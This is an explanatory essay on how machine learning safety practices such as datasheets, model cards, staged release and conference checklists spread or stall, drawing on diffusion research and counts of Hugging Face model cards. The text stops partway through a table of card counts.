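# How safety practices spread or stall among machine learning researchers

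## What are these practices, and how can one tell that they have spread?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program, called a model, derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2018, people in the field have proposed safety practices, which are repeatable ways of doing, reporting or releasing research that are meant to reduce harm or let outsiders check a researcher's claims. They include documents that accompany a dataset or model, forms that researchers fill in for their papers, and ways of testing a model and timing its release.

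No single body governs machine learning, so each practice has had to spread from the people who thought of it to everyone else, a process social scientists call diffusion. It is hard to establish how far each practice has spread. For example, most models in a collection can have a model card even though most lack a usable account of their faults.

### The practices in order of appearance

A datasheet is a document that sets out how a dataset came about, what it contains and how others may use it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. The paper lists questions about each stage of a dataset's life, from the motive for collecting it to its maintenance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty of these questions.

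The counterpart for models is the model card, a page or two on what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) sets out nine sections for the card and puts most weight on test results for separate groups of people. An average can hide large differences between groups. Gebru and colleagues recount that an earlier test of three commercial programs for classifying gender from faces found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

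Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and watching for harm between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It released the smallest of four versions in February and held back the largest until November, out of concern about fake news and automated abuse (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). As *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out, the practice has never had a standard timetable, so it is unclear how long the pauses must be for a release to count as staged.

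In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist, a form on which authors state whether their paper gives the code, data and details that others would need to repeat the work. The organisers tried it out on accepted papers in January and made it compulsory for submissions in May, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020).

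In 2020, NeurIPS added the impact statement, a passage in a paper on how the work might affect society. The announcement, reproduced in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), asked for consequences "both positive and negative". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors had little official guidance on how to write it, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) records. A year later, the organisers included a question about negative effects in the paper checklist.

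Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. The method began in military war games and moved into cybersecurity before it reached AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

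A system card, in current use, is a company's report on the capabilities, risks and safety tests of a model it releases. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) used the name in its original sense, for a pilot that explained to ordinary users how several models together rank the posts in an Instagram feed. The card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) instead covers the dangers of a new language model and the steps OpenAI took before release. OpenAI admits in it that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". In a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration.

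| Date | Practice | Early landmark | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Datasheet | Proposal by Gebru and colleagues | Makers of datasets |
| October 2018 | Model card | Proposal by Mitchell and colleagues | Developers of models |
| February to November 2019 | Staged release | GPT-2 | Companies and laboratories |
| May 2019 | Reproducibility checklist | Compulsory at NeurIPS | Authors of papers |
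| 2020 | Impact statement | NeurIPS call for papers | Authors of papers |
| February 2022 | System card | Instagram pilot by Meta | Companies |
| From late 2022 | Red-teaming of AI | DEF CON exercise, 2023 | Companies and outside testers |

### Who can require what of whom

Adoption is the first regular use of a practice. The adopter can be an individual researcher, a conference, a platform that hosts models, or a company that trains them. These adopters differ a good deal in how much power they have over other people.

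An individual researcher can write a datasheet without asking anyone, but can rarely make a colleague write one. Many do not feel free to act even in their own work. *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures* (Berman, 2023), in its survey of earlier work, cites interviews and field studies in which public-sector practitioners knew the ethical problems well but lacked the tools and backing to address them. Another study it cites found practitioners who thought regulators, clients and employers set the ethical limits, and who expected users to take responsibility once they had the system.

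Conferences can influence researchers' practices because researchers want to publish. NeurIPS makes its paper checklist mandatory in 2026, reserves the right to reject work that breaches its code of ethics, and can revoke a paper's publication afterwards. It is less strict about documentation, and says in its handbook that researchers "should" describe data and models through structured templates, such as model cards and datasheets. ICML, another large machine learning conference, encourages authors to submit code in 2026 and considers its availability when deciding on papers, but does not require it. These policies apply only to people who submit papers, so organisers cannot penalise a company that never writes up a model for a conference.

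Platforms that host models can reach people who will never write a paper, since anyone, including a hobbyist, can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest of them. A platform could refuse every upload that lacks a model card, but Hugging Face evidently does not, since about a third of its models had no card in the count given in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). It relies on defaults instead. The card is the standard introductory document on a model's page, according to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024), and the site offers a tool for writing one. Platforms have no control over models that their owners keep on private servers.

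The company that trains a model can instruct its staff to test it and write up the results. It can also set terms for outsiders. When OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with research partners before release, some of them first signed a legal agreement on how they would use the model. It is harder to require anything of the company itself, and doing so mostly takes a government. An executive order by US President Biden in October 2023 called for developers of the riskiest models to share the results of their red-team tests, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order no longer stands.

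Whether model cards have caught on depends on where one looks, because they are a default on Hugging Face but a suggestion at NeurIPS.

### Four measures of uptake

Judging whether a practice has spread also requires a measure. Medicine has been thinking about this for longer, because hospitals often take up a proven treatment badly and then wonder why patients do no better. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) uses terms that separate how a treatment is taken up from whether patients recover. Adoption is the decision to use something, or the first action to use it. Penetration is the number of people who receive it divided by the number who could. Fidelity is the degree to which staff carry it out as intended.

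Most arguments about whether a practice has spread in machine learning concern four measures: how many people know of it, how many use it, how fully they use it, and whether it changes results. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a platform hosts 100 models, each by a different developer.

- 90 of the developers have heard of model cards.
- 60 of the models have a card.
- 10 of those cards contain any limitation of the model.
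- In 2 cases somebody reads the limitation and picks a more suitable model.

Uptake is then 90%, 60%, 10% or 2%, and nobody who quotes one of these figures is lying. A bit of arithmetic links the middle two. The share of models with an informative card is the share with a card times the share of cards that are informative:

60/100 × 10/60 = 10/100

If the platform generated a blank card for each of the remaining 40 models, use would rise to 100%, but the share of cards that state a limitation would fall from 17% to 10%. The product of the two figures would stay at 10%.

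Discussions easily slip from one measure of spread to another. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites the use of model cards on Hugging Face as evidence that model cards and datasheets are popular, alongside the citation counts of the papers that described them, over 2,000 each. A citation shows that an author knew of the paper, but that author may never have written a card and may have cited the paper to criticise it. Counting cards gives better evidence of use, but only weak evidence of anything beyond use, since a card can be as short as 11 characters, the minimum in the *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* data.

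Results are the hardest to measure, and few people have tried. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed some 32,000 model cards, included an intervention study that found the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. That gives developers a selfish reason to write one. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to keep people from using models where they do not fit, and a card that did this well would sometimes reduce downloads. Medicine has not solved the problem either. Proctor and colleagues reviewed 400 studies and found that few had tested whether better implementation led to better health.

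### Surface compliance

Researchers who use a practice often fail to use it fully because of surface compliance, which means meeting the form of a practice, such as filling in a box, without doing what it asks for. Gebru and colleagues anticipated this problem. They worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, warned against treating them as a checklist, and opposed automating the datasheet, because they wanted the makers of a dataset to think about it while there was still time to change it. A datasheet that software fills in afterwards might inform readers well and still not prompt that thinking.

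A hospital in Vienna made the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist mandatory in 2011. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, later checked the records of 103 operations there and found the checklist in 93% of them, but staff had ticked every item in 22%. Whether staff complete the checklist may matter to patients. Bekos and colleagues cite a cohort study in which the odds of death around surgery were less than half as high when staff had completed the checklist, with no detectable benefit when they had left it incomplete. Staff may, however, finish the form more often when an operation is going smoothly, which could explain some of that result.

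A completed form does not prove that staff carried out every item on it. In the interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital workers described staff ticking items they had not carried out. Bekos and colleagues, by contrast, thought this highly unlikely.

Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that "red-teaming" has no settled meaning in AI, and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Two companies may both report red-teaming when one spent months on it and the other an afternoon.

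Brevity alone does not prove surface compliance, though. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets and openly uses a shorter format for the rest, because full datasheets for all of them would have taken too much work. In 2020, NeurIPS made allowance for theorists who could foresee no effect of their work on society. Outsiders cannot see how hard someone thought, so researchers rely on signs such as length, blank fields and copied text, each of which will sometimes make an honest answer look like surface compliance.

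### Why counts mislead

A few popular models can account for most downloads, so counting downloads can give a very different result from counting models. If the ten most popular of the 100 invented models all have cards and account for 90% of downloads, and the other 90 share the rest evenly, about 96% of downloads go to a model with a card, although 40 models have none. The share of downloads is more useful for questions about the typical user, and the share of models for questions about developers' habits. Studies often sample the most popular models because it is practical, which raises the share found to have cards. Gao and colleagues found cards for 1,869 of the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a far higher share than among all models there.

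A card on the page does not show that the developer adopted the practice, because the Hugging Face team may have written it. Gao and colleagues found many cards with a disclaimer saying so.

Another weakness of checklists is that authors report on themselves, usually while hoping to have their paper accepted. In 2019, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had supplied code, and reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors answered yes. Some authors may have overstated what they supplied, and some reviewers may have missed a link.

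An increase that follows a new rule may not be due to the rule. Suppose the number of models with a card rose from 40 to 50 to 60 over three years, the platform then made cards compulsory, and the next count was 70. The number was already rising by ten a year, so the last increase might have happened without the rule. Code sharing is a real example. Pineau and colleagues observed that it was rising across conferences with only soft encouragement from the organisers. The population changes as well. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by nearly 40% between 2018 and 2019, so a shift in the answers may partly reflect a change in who submitted.

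To show that a rule caused a rise in a practice, one needs at least the trend from before the rule, and preferably a similar conference or platform without the rule for comparison. Giving the form to a randomly chosen half of the authors would be better still. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process.

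## What does research on diffusion say makes a practice spread?

Most research on diffusion concerns farmers, doctors and consumers, and most of the innovations studied benefit the person who adopts them. Safety practices often benefit somebody else, so the findings only partly apply to them. Researchers also disagree about where to look for the cause of an innovation's spread. Some study the innovation itself, while others study how many people already use it, how those people are connected, or what pressures act on their employers.

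### Five attributes of an innovation

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who started out interviewing Iowa farmers about weed spray, gathered decades of this work into a textbook. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, lists five attributes that help to explain why some innovations spread faster than others:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces, whether in money, prestige, convenience or satisfaction.
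- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption.
- Trialability is how far people can try it on a small scale first. Every farmer in one Iowa study planted hybrid seed corn on part of the land before planting it on all of it.
- Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Solar water heaters in California tend to cluster, with three or four on one block and none on many others.

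Rogers considers the first two the most important. All five describe how an innovation looks to its potential adopters, who may see it very differently from its inventor.

Rogers illustrates this with a health worker who spent two years trying to persuade the 200 families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. Eleven families took it up. The health worker talked about germs, but the villagers classed food and drink as "hot" or "cold" whatever its temperature, and by custom only sick people drank boiled water, so a healthy person who boiled it was breaking a norm. One woman boiled hers every morning because she thought of herself as ill. A household survey would have counted her as an adopter, although she did not know what germs were.

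Good evidence does not guarantee adoption either. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three by halfway through the voyage. A navy physician, James Lind, got a similar result in 1747. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, though it readily took up new ships and guns in the meantime. Rogers attributes the delay partly to rival remedies, each with its own champions, and partly to Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine. Weiner, Meza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Changing hearts and minds* that people also want to know what an innovation will do in their own situation, and they can often learn more about that from a respected colleague than from a trial.

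The table rates two safety practices on the five attributes, as an illustration.

| Attribute | Model card | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Low to moderate: a card may bring some extra downloads | Low: a rival can release first |
| Compatibility | High: programmers already write documentation | Mixed: it conflicts with the habit of sharing models openly |
| Complexity | Low for a short card, high for one with separate tests for each group of people | High: someone must decide what to watch for and how long to wait |
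| Trialability | High: a developer can write one card and stop | Moderate: a company can try it once, but only on a model worth holding back |
| Observability | People can see the card, but not the misuse it prevents | People can see the delay, but not the harm it prevents |

On these ratings, model cards should spread further than staged release, and short cards further than thorough ones. But the ratings are judgements made with some knowledge of what happened later. This is a general weakness of such explanations, because once a practice has caught on, it is easy to decide that it had a large relative advantage. A fair test would be to have researchers rate several new practices and check a few years later which had spread.

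Rogers also found that innovations spread faster and last longer when adopters can alter them, which he calls re-invention. A developer who is allowed to leave out the difficult parts of a model card will probably adopt it sooner, but then the difficult parts do not spread.

### Why prevention spreads slowly

A preventive innovation is something people adopt now to avoid a harm that might come later. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms, flood insurance and low-salt diets as examples. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to the delay before they bring any reward.

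The benefit of prevention is hard to observe as well as delayed, because it is a harm that does not occur. Suppose a safety test takes 20 hours per model, and without it one release in 200 would cause serious harm. After 200 releases, developers have spent 4,000 hours on testing. If the test works perfectly, they have seen no harm and cannot tell which release would have caused it.

To see the benefit, developers who ran the test would have to compare themselves with developers who skipped it. Lancaster could make this comparison because three of his ships had no lemon juice and scurvy was common. It is much harder when the harm is rare. If each untested release had a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that 200 of them caused none would be (199/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the developers who skipped the test would then have the same clean record as those who ran it.

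Who benefits from a practice also matters. A household that buys flood insurance gets the payout itself, but a developer who documents a model's faults mostly protects strangers who will never know. So the developer's relative advantage has to come from something else, such as a better reputation or an accepted paper. This applies less to some practices, such as recording the details needed to repeat an experiment, which also helps the researcher who wants to repeat it next year.

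### How fast: the Bass model

Rogers's attributes give no timetable. For that, researchers often use a model that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Complex Contagions*, describe it as one of the first influential models of how innovations spread. It has one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

- t is time, here in years.
- F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. It runs from 0 to 1.
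- dF/dt is the speed at which that share is growing.
- 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt.
- p is the rate at which people adopt without any influence from earlier adopters, for example because they read an announcement.
- q is the strength of imitation. It is multiplied by F because there is more to imitate when more people have adopted.

Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. At the start F is 0, so people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. When half have adopted, each of the others adopts at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22 a year. Since only half are left, the total grows by 0.22 × 0.5, or 11% a year. Later, growth slows because few people remain. The result is an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at

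t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With these values, adoption is fastest after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years. If p is a tenth as large, at 0.003, adoption is fastest after about 12.6 years.

| Years since the start | Adopters if p = 0.03 | Adopters if p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 81% | 26% |
| 15 | 97% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99% | 94% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on machine learning, but they show why it is risky to judge a practice early. After five years the slower practice has reached 4% and looks like a failure, though in the model nearly everyone eventually adopts it. Imitation also makes adoption much faster. With p = 0.03, half of the adopters would take 23 years to adopt the practice without imitation, compared with about six and a half years when q is 0.38.

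Rogers observes that adoption tends to take off between 10% and 20%, once people start hearing about an innovation from their peers. The curve passes 10% after a little over two years in the first example and after about seven in the second. In the equation, however, growth speeds up from the start, with no sudden change at that point.

The Bass model cannot represent a stall, which is an important limitation for safety practices. F is a share of eventual adopters, so it always approaches 100%. If a practice stops at 30% of researchers, one can fit the curve only by deciding, after the fact, that the other 70% were never going to adopt. The model also has trouble with new rules, which can raise use from a few per cent to nearly everyone in a single year.

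### When one adopter is not enough

The Bass model assumes that each adopter has the same influence on everyone who has not yet adopted. In practice, people mostly see what their own contacts do, and one contact may not convince them. When people need to see several others adopt a practice before they adopt it themselves, its spread is called complex contagion. The number of adopters a person needs to see is that person's threshold. A simple contagion, such as measles, can pass through a single contact.

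Guilbeault and colleagues give several reasons why one contact might not be enough to persuade someone to adopt something new. A fax machine is of little use if only one acquaintance has one. Doctors who feared stepping outside accepted practice have held back from a new treatment, even after its official approval, until they saw several colleagues using it. Company boards worried about their reputation have waited for several similar firms to adopt a new management practice first. In general, people are likely to need more than one example when something is costly, difficult or unfamiliar.

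The pattern of contacts makes a large difference to how a practice spreads. Imagine 100 people in a ring, numbered in order. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts the practice once two of those four have. Persons 1 and 2 adopt first. Person 3 knows both, and so adopts. Person 4 knows 2 and 3, and adopts next. The same happens in the other direction, so two more people adopt in every round, and the whole ring has adopted after 49 rounds.

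If the same 100 people each have four contacts chosen at random, the practice usually stalls at the first two adopters. These two know each other, and each has three other contacts. Nobody else adopts unless a third person knows both of them, and the chance of that is less than one in ten.

If one adopter were enough to persuade a person, the practice would reach everyone in the random network within a few rounds, compared with 25 in the ring, because random ties act as shortcuts. A network can therefore spread news of a practice quickly but be poor at spreading the practice itself. Guilbeault and colleagues use this to explain why HIV spread quickly through networks of casual contacts while preventive measures failed to spread through the same networks.

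Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each joined an online community and got a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Centola randomly assigned people to either a clustered network, where a person's buddies tended to be buddies of one another, or a random network, where they did not. People had the same number of buddies in both. Centola then tracked how registration spread for a health forum that nobody outside the study knew about. When a person registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same.

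Centola ran six three-week trials, each comparing a clustered network with a random one. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered for the forum, against 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after only one, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

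The comparison between networks is strong evidence because Centola assigned people to them at random. The figures on return visits are weaker evidence because he did not assign the number of invitations, so people who received three may have differed in other ways from people who received one. Registering for a website is also far easier than most changes of habit. Centola expected reinforcement to matter even more for more demanding behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

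Later work has shown that clustering helps less often than this suggests. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who, unlike those in the ring, don't follow the threshold strictly. They have a small chance of adopting before they have seen enough adopters to reach it, and a higher chance, but not certainty, afterward. Random ties then reach more people. If three connected people adopt first and everyone has six contacts, they reach 14 others in the first step in a random network, but only six in a clustered one. Clustered ties provide more reinforcement, since more of those six hear from several adopters.

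In most of the cases that Wan and colleagues simulated, the practice spread at least as far in random networks as in clustered ones. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did better by 5% in only 22% of the combinations of adoption probabilities. Clustering helped mainly when people almost never adopted below the threshold and almost always did above it. It helped less when adopters stayed influential for a long time. The 22% is a share of simulated settings, not of real behaviours, and nobody knows which settings match most safety practices. But a model card stays on a public page for years, which is a reason to think that clustering matters less for cards than for habits that only colleagues in the same laboratory can see.

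People's existing beliefs may also affect whether a practice spreads. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2024) simulates people who each hold several linked beliefs and prefer them to be consistent. Among people whose beliefs conflicted, a consistent set of beliefs spread like a simple contagion, and it spread best on random networks. When it had to replace another consistent set, people needed repeated exposure, and it spread better on clustered networks. If this holds outside the simulation, a student with no habits yet might pick up a safety practice from one adviser, while a researcher who has long believed that documentation is a waste of time would need to see several colleagues change.

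The best field evidence comes from farming. In a review, Guilbeault and colleagues describe a trial in 200 villages in Malawi, where researchers trained a few farmers in each village to plant maize in pits. The researchers used a complex contagion model to choose the farmers in some villages and let local leaders choose them in others. Three years later, the method had not spread at all in 45% of the villages where leaders chose. Uptake was 56% more likely in the villages where researchers used the model. Centola, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the review, so it is not a neutral account, but other researchers ran the trial.

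### Committed minorities

A minority whose members never give in can overturn what everyone else does if it is large enough. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that estimates of this tipping point from experiments and theory usually fall between 20% and 30% of the population. It cites 2018 experiments in which committed minorities changed conventions in groups of people, and 2021 experiments in which researchers could predict the tipping point from features of the group. Rogers's 10% to 20% is a different quantity, the share of ordinary adopters at which growth takes off.

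These results concern conventions, which are habits that people keep because everyone else does, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. They don't show that a quarter of machine learning researchers could convert the rest by holding firm. Switching conventions takes little effort once others have switched, and being the odd one out is a nuisance. A researcher gains much less from matching colleagues who write datasheets, and writing one takes time however many of them do it. Shymanski and colleagues separate conventions from norms that people enforce with penalties, which their model leaves out.

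Their simulation also suggests that there may be no fixed threshold. Each ordinary person copies what most neighbours have been doing recently, while members of a committed minority move around. In many versions, the minority always won eventually. Its size and movement affected how long that took, and movement sped things up most. The result depends on the minority never giving up, which is hard for researchers who also have papers to finish.

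### Three pressures on organisations

The adopters discussed so far have been individuals, but companies and conferences make the decisions about many safety practices. These organisations have lawyers, competitors and reputations, and they can adopt a practice that few of their members want. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 essay by two sociologists, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike.

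Coercion comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government that can fine it or a customer who can leave. It should be strongest where the organisation has few alternatives. A researcher who needs a paper at a particular conference depends on that conference in a similar way.

When managers do not know what works, they copy an organisation that seems successful, which at least protects them from blame. AI safety is open to this kind of imitation because nobody can say with confidence how much testing is enough. But if a company copies a leading rival's safety report, this shows only that it respects or fears the rival, not that the report works.

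People who trained in the same departments tend to agree about what good work looks like, and they take these professional norms with them when they change jobs. Norms may act slowly, but they can last after a rule is gone because people have come to think of the practice as part of the job.

Coercion, imitation and professional norms are hard to tell apart from the outside. If five companies publish similar safety reports within a year, they may be preparing for a law, copying the first company, or employing people who all expect such a report. The order of events gives some clues. Coerced adoptions should cluster around a deadline and occur only among the organisations that the rule covers. Imitation should follow adoption by a prominent organisation, and adoption driven by professional norms should follow the hiring of people who hold them.

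Similarity between organisations can result from diffusion but does not itself cause it. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that researchers long reversed this original idea by using "isomorphism", the technical word for growing alike, to explain diffusion. Organisations can also grow apart, and Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, criticises this line of research for overlooking cases in which institutions do so. A company might, for instance, make a selling point of refusing a practice its competitors have adopted.

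### Form without substance

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations often adopt rules, departments and procedures because outsiders expect them to, and not because these help to get the work done, as most theories had assumed. An organisation that lacks the expected features risks looking negligent. Having them makes it look responsible, which can make it easier to get money, staff and the benefit of the doubt, whether or not the features do anything.

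Several of their examples concern safety. Organisations need safety rules and safety departments to avoid charges of negligence, and they need No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement". Another example is an economic forecast commissioned to reassure investors, which perhaps nobody reads or believes. If the company's plan fails, managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were prudent.

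On this account, the gap between form and work can last because what outsiders expect often conflicts with what is efficient. Following every rule would slow an organisation down, but dropping the rules would lose it support, so it keeps them on paper and lets its staff work in their own way. It also avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap, and relies on good faith instead. Sociologists call this decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying, because the person who writes the policy may be sincere but have no say over the people who do the work.

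Meyer and Rowan expect surface compliance most where output is hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but has a much harder time telling whether a school has educated someone. They put research and development units in the same group as schools. Safety work is an extreme case because, as noted earlier, a good safety team and a lucky one can have identical records. If Meyer and Rowan are right, surface compliance will be common wherever outsiders can see that a document exists but cannot easily check what is in it.

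Practices adopted for show can still be useful. A safety department set up to impress regulators still employs people whose job is safety, and some of them will take it seriously. A published promise also gives critics something to quote. Meyer and Rowan's argument explains why a gap between formal policy and practice opens and persists, but it explains less about when the gap closes.

A simpler explanation for many empty forms is that people are busy. A researcher who types "not applicable" an hour before a deadline may be short of time and not thinking about legitimacy at all. A shorter form should help if the problem is time, but will do little if the form exists mainly for outsiders to see.

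### What to expect of a safety practice

Each theory implies a different pattern of adoption, and each would be in trouble if the facts turned out otherwise.

| Theory | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers's attributes | Practices that are cheap and useful to the adopter spread first, and purely preventive ones lag | A costly practice with no private benefit spreads quickly without a rule |
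| Bass model | Slow growth, then fast, then slow, until everyone in the pool has adopted | Growth stops early and does not resume |
| Complex contagion | Adoption fills one laboratory or subfield before it reaches the next | Isolated researchers adopt as readily as those with several adopters around them |
| Committed minority | Little change until a firm minority is large enough, then a rapid switch | A large and firm minority persists for years without converting others |
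| Three pressures | Organisations adopt in groups, after a rule, a prominent example or a wave of hiring | Adoption bears no relation to who depends on whom or who hires from where |
| Meyer and Rowan | Documents multiply while the work behind them stays much the same | Detailed checks find that work changed as much as the paperwork |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same practice. A company might adopt safety reports because a competitor did, and its staff might then take the reports seriously only in teams where several people already cared. The company's adoption would support DiMaggio and Powell, and the staff's response would support the theory of complex contagion.

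The theories differ most over what happens when a rule ends. Suppose a conference stops requiring a statement that nearly all its authors used to write. If relative advantage drives adoption, authors who found the statement useful will keep writing it and the rest will stop. If the rule worked through coercion alone, almost everyone will stop at once. If professional norms took hold, people who had come to see the statement as part of a proper paper will keep writing it. On Meyer and Rowan's account, authors will keep including it, even with little thought, for as long as reviewers or funders look for it.

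Guilbeault and colleagues describe a study of Skype, the internet telephone service, in which people were more likely to join when a larger share of their contacts had joined, but left on their own, with no sign of a cascade. This pattern may not hold for authors who stop including a statement in their papers. Leaving Skype is a private decision, but an author drops a statement in a published paper, where colleagues can see that nothing happened to the author as a result. Under complex contagion, each author who stops could make it easier for the next to stop.

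## Why did model cards and datasheets spread widely but often say little?

Model cards and datasheets are a good test of these theories because researchers have counted and read thousands of them since 2022. Both began as proposals by small groups of researchers who could not make anyone use them.

### What the two proposals ask for

Gebru and colleagues circulated a first draft of their datasheet in March 2018 and spent about a year revising the questions. They sorted them into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset:

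- Motivation: why the makers created the dataset and who paid for it.
- Composition: what it contains, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify the people in it.
- Collection: how the makers got the data, and whether the people concerned knew and consented.
- Preprocessing: how they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the raw version.
- Uses: what people have done with it, and what nobody should do with it.
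- Distribution: who can have it and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who looks after it and corrects errors.

The researchers who developed datasheets tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid an early version's separate section on legal and ethical matters, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

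The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They wrote two example cards, one for a smile detection model and one for a toxic comment detection model. Companies could leave out proprietary details, and anyone could adapt the sections.

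Some fields in a model card take a minute to fill in, because the developer already knows the model's type and release date. The quantitative analyses take much more work because they require separate results for each relevant group and for combinations such as age and sex. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that datasets suitable for such tests were not yet common.

### How documentation became routine

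By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets internally, and Google had published a shorter version, the data card, with its Open Images dataset. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists Google, Nvidia and Salesforce among the companies that had adopted model cards for some of their public models.

Hugging Face did more than any other company to make model cards common. Programmers traditionally introduce their software in a text file called a README. Hugging Face displays each model's README on its page, labeled "Model Card". Bhat and colleagues point out that the site does not check the file's contents when a developer publishes a model. So a developer who would have written a README anyway now has a model card, possibly without having heard of the proposal. The site offers a similar template for datasets, called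 the dataset card, with five sections.

Conference rules on documentation have concentrated on datasets. NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes how the track's rules became stricter. The organisers first encouraged authors to use datasheets or a similar framework, then required them to state a valid licence in 2022, and by 2025 also required standardised metadata. ICML and ICLR, two other large machine learning conferences, asked for neither a checklist nor a datasheet with such papers.

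The metadata format, Croissant, is a standard way to describe datasets so that software can read the descriptions. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found Croissant files for 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 track, or 85.7%. Nearly all the papers without a file gave no public address for their data. Of the 425 papers that did give an address, 423 had a file.

That is close to perfect, but it only shows that a file exists. Software can produce much of that file, and *Croissant Baker* and *CroissantMiner* (2026) both aim to automate the work.

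### How many models and datasets have a card

The earliest large count is from July 2022. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found non-empty cards for 21,902 of the 55,280 models and 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face.

Three months later, *What's documented in AI?* found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but its totals work out to 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

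The same pattern is stronger for datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 14,011 of 24,065 datasets had a card as of March 2023, but 6,578 of those cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets with non-empty cards, less than a third of the total, accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest count of popular models. Of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, only two had no card.

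| Date | Counted on Hugging Face | Share with a card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | All 55,280 models | 39.6% | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues |
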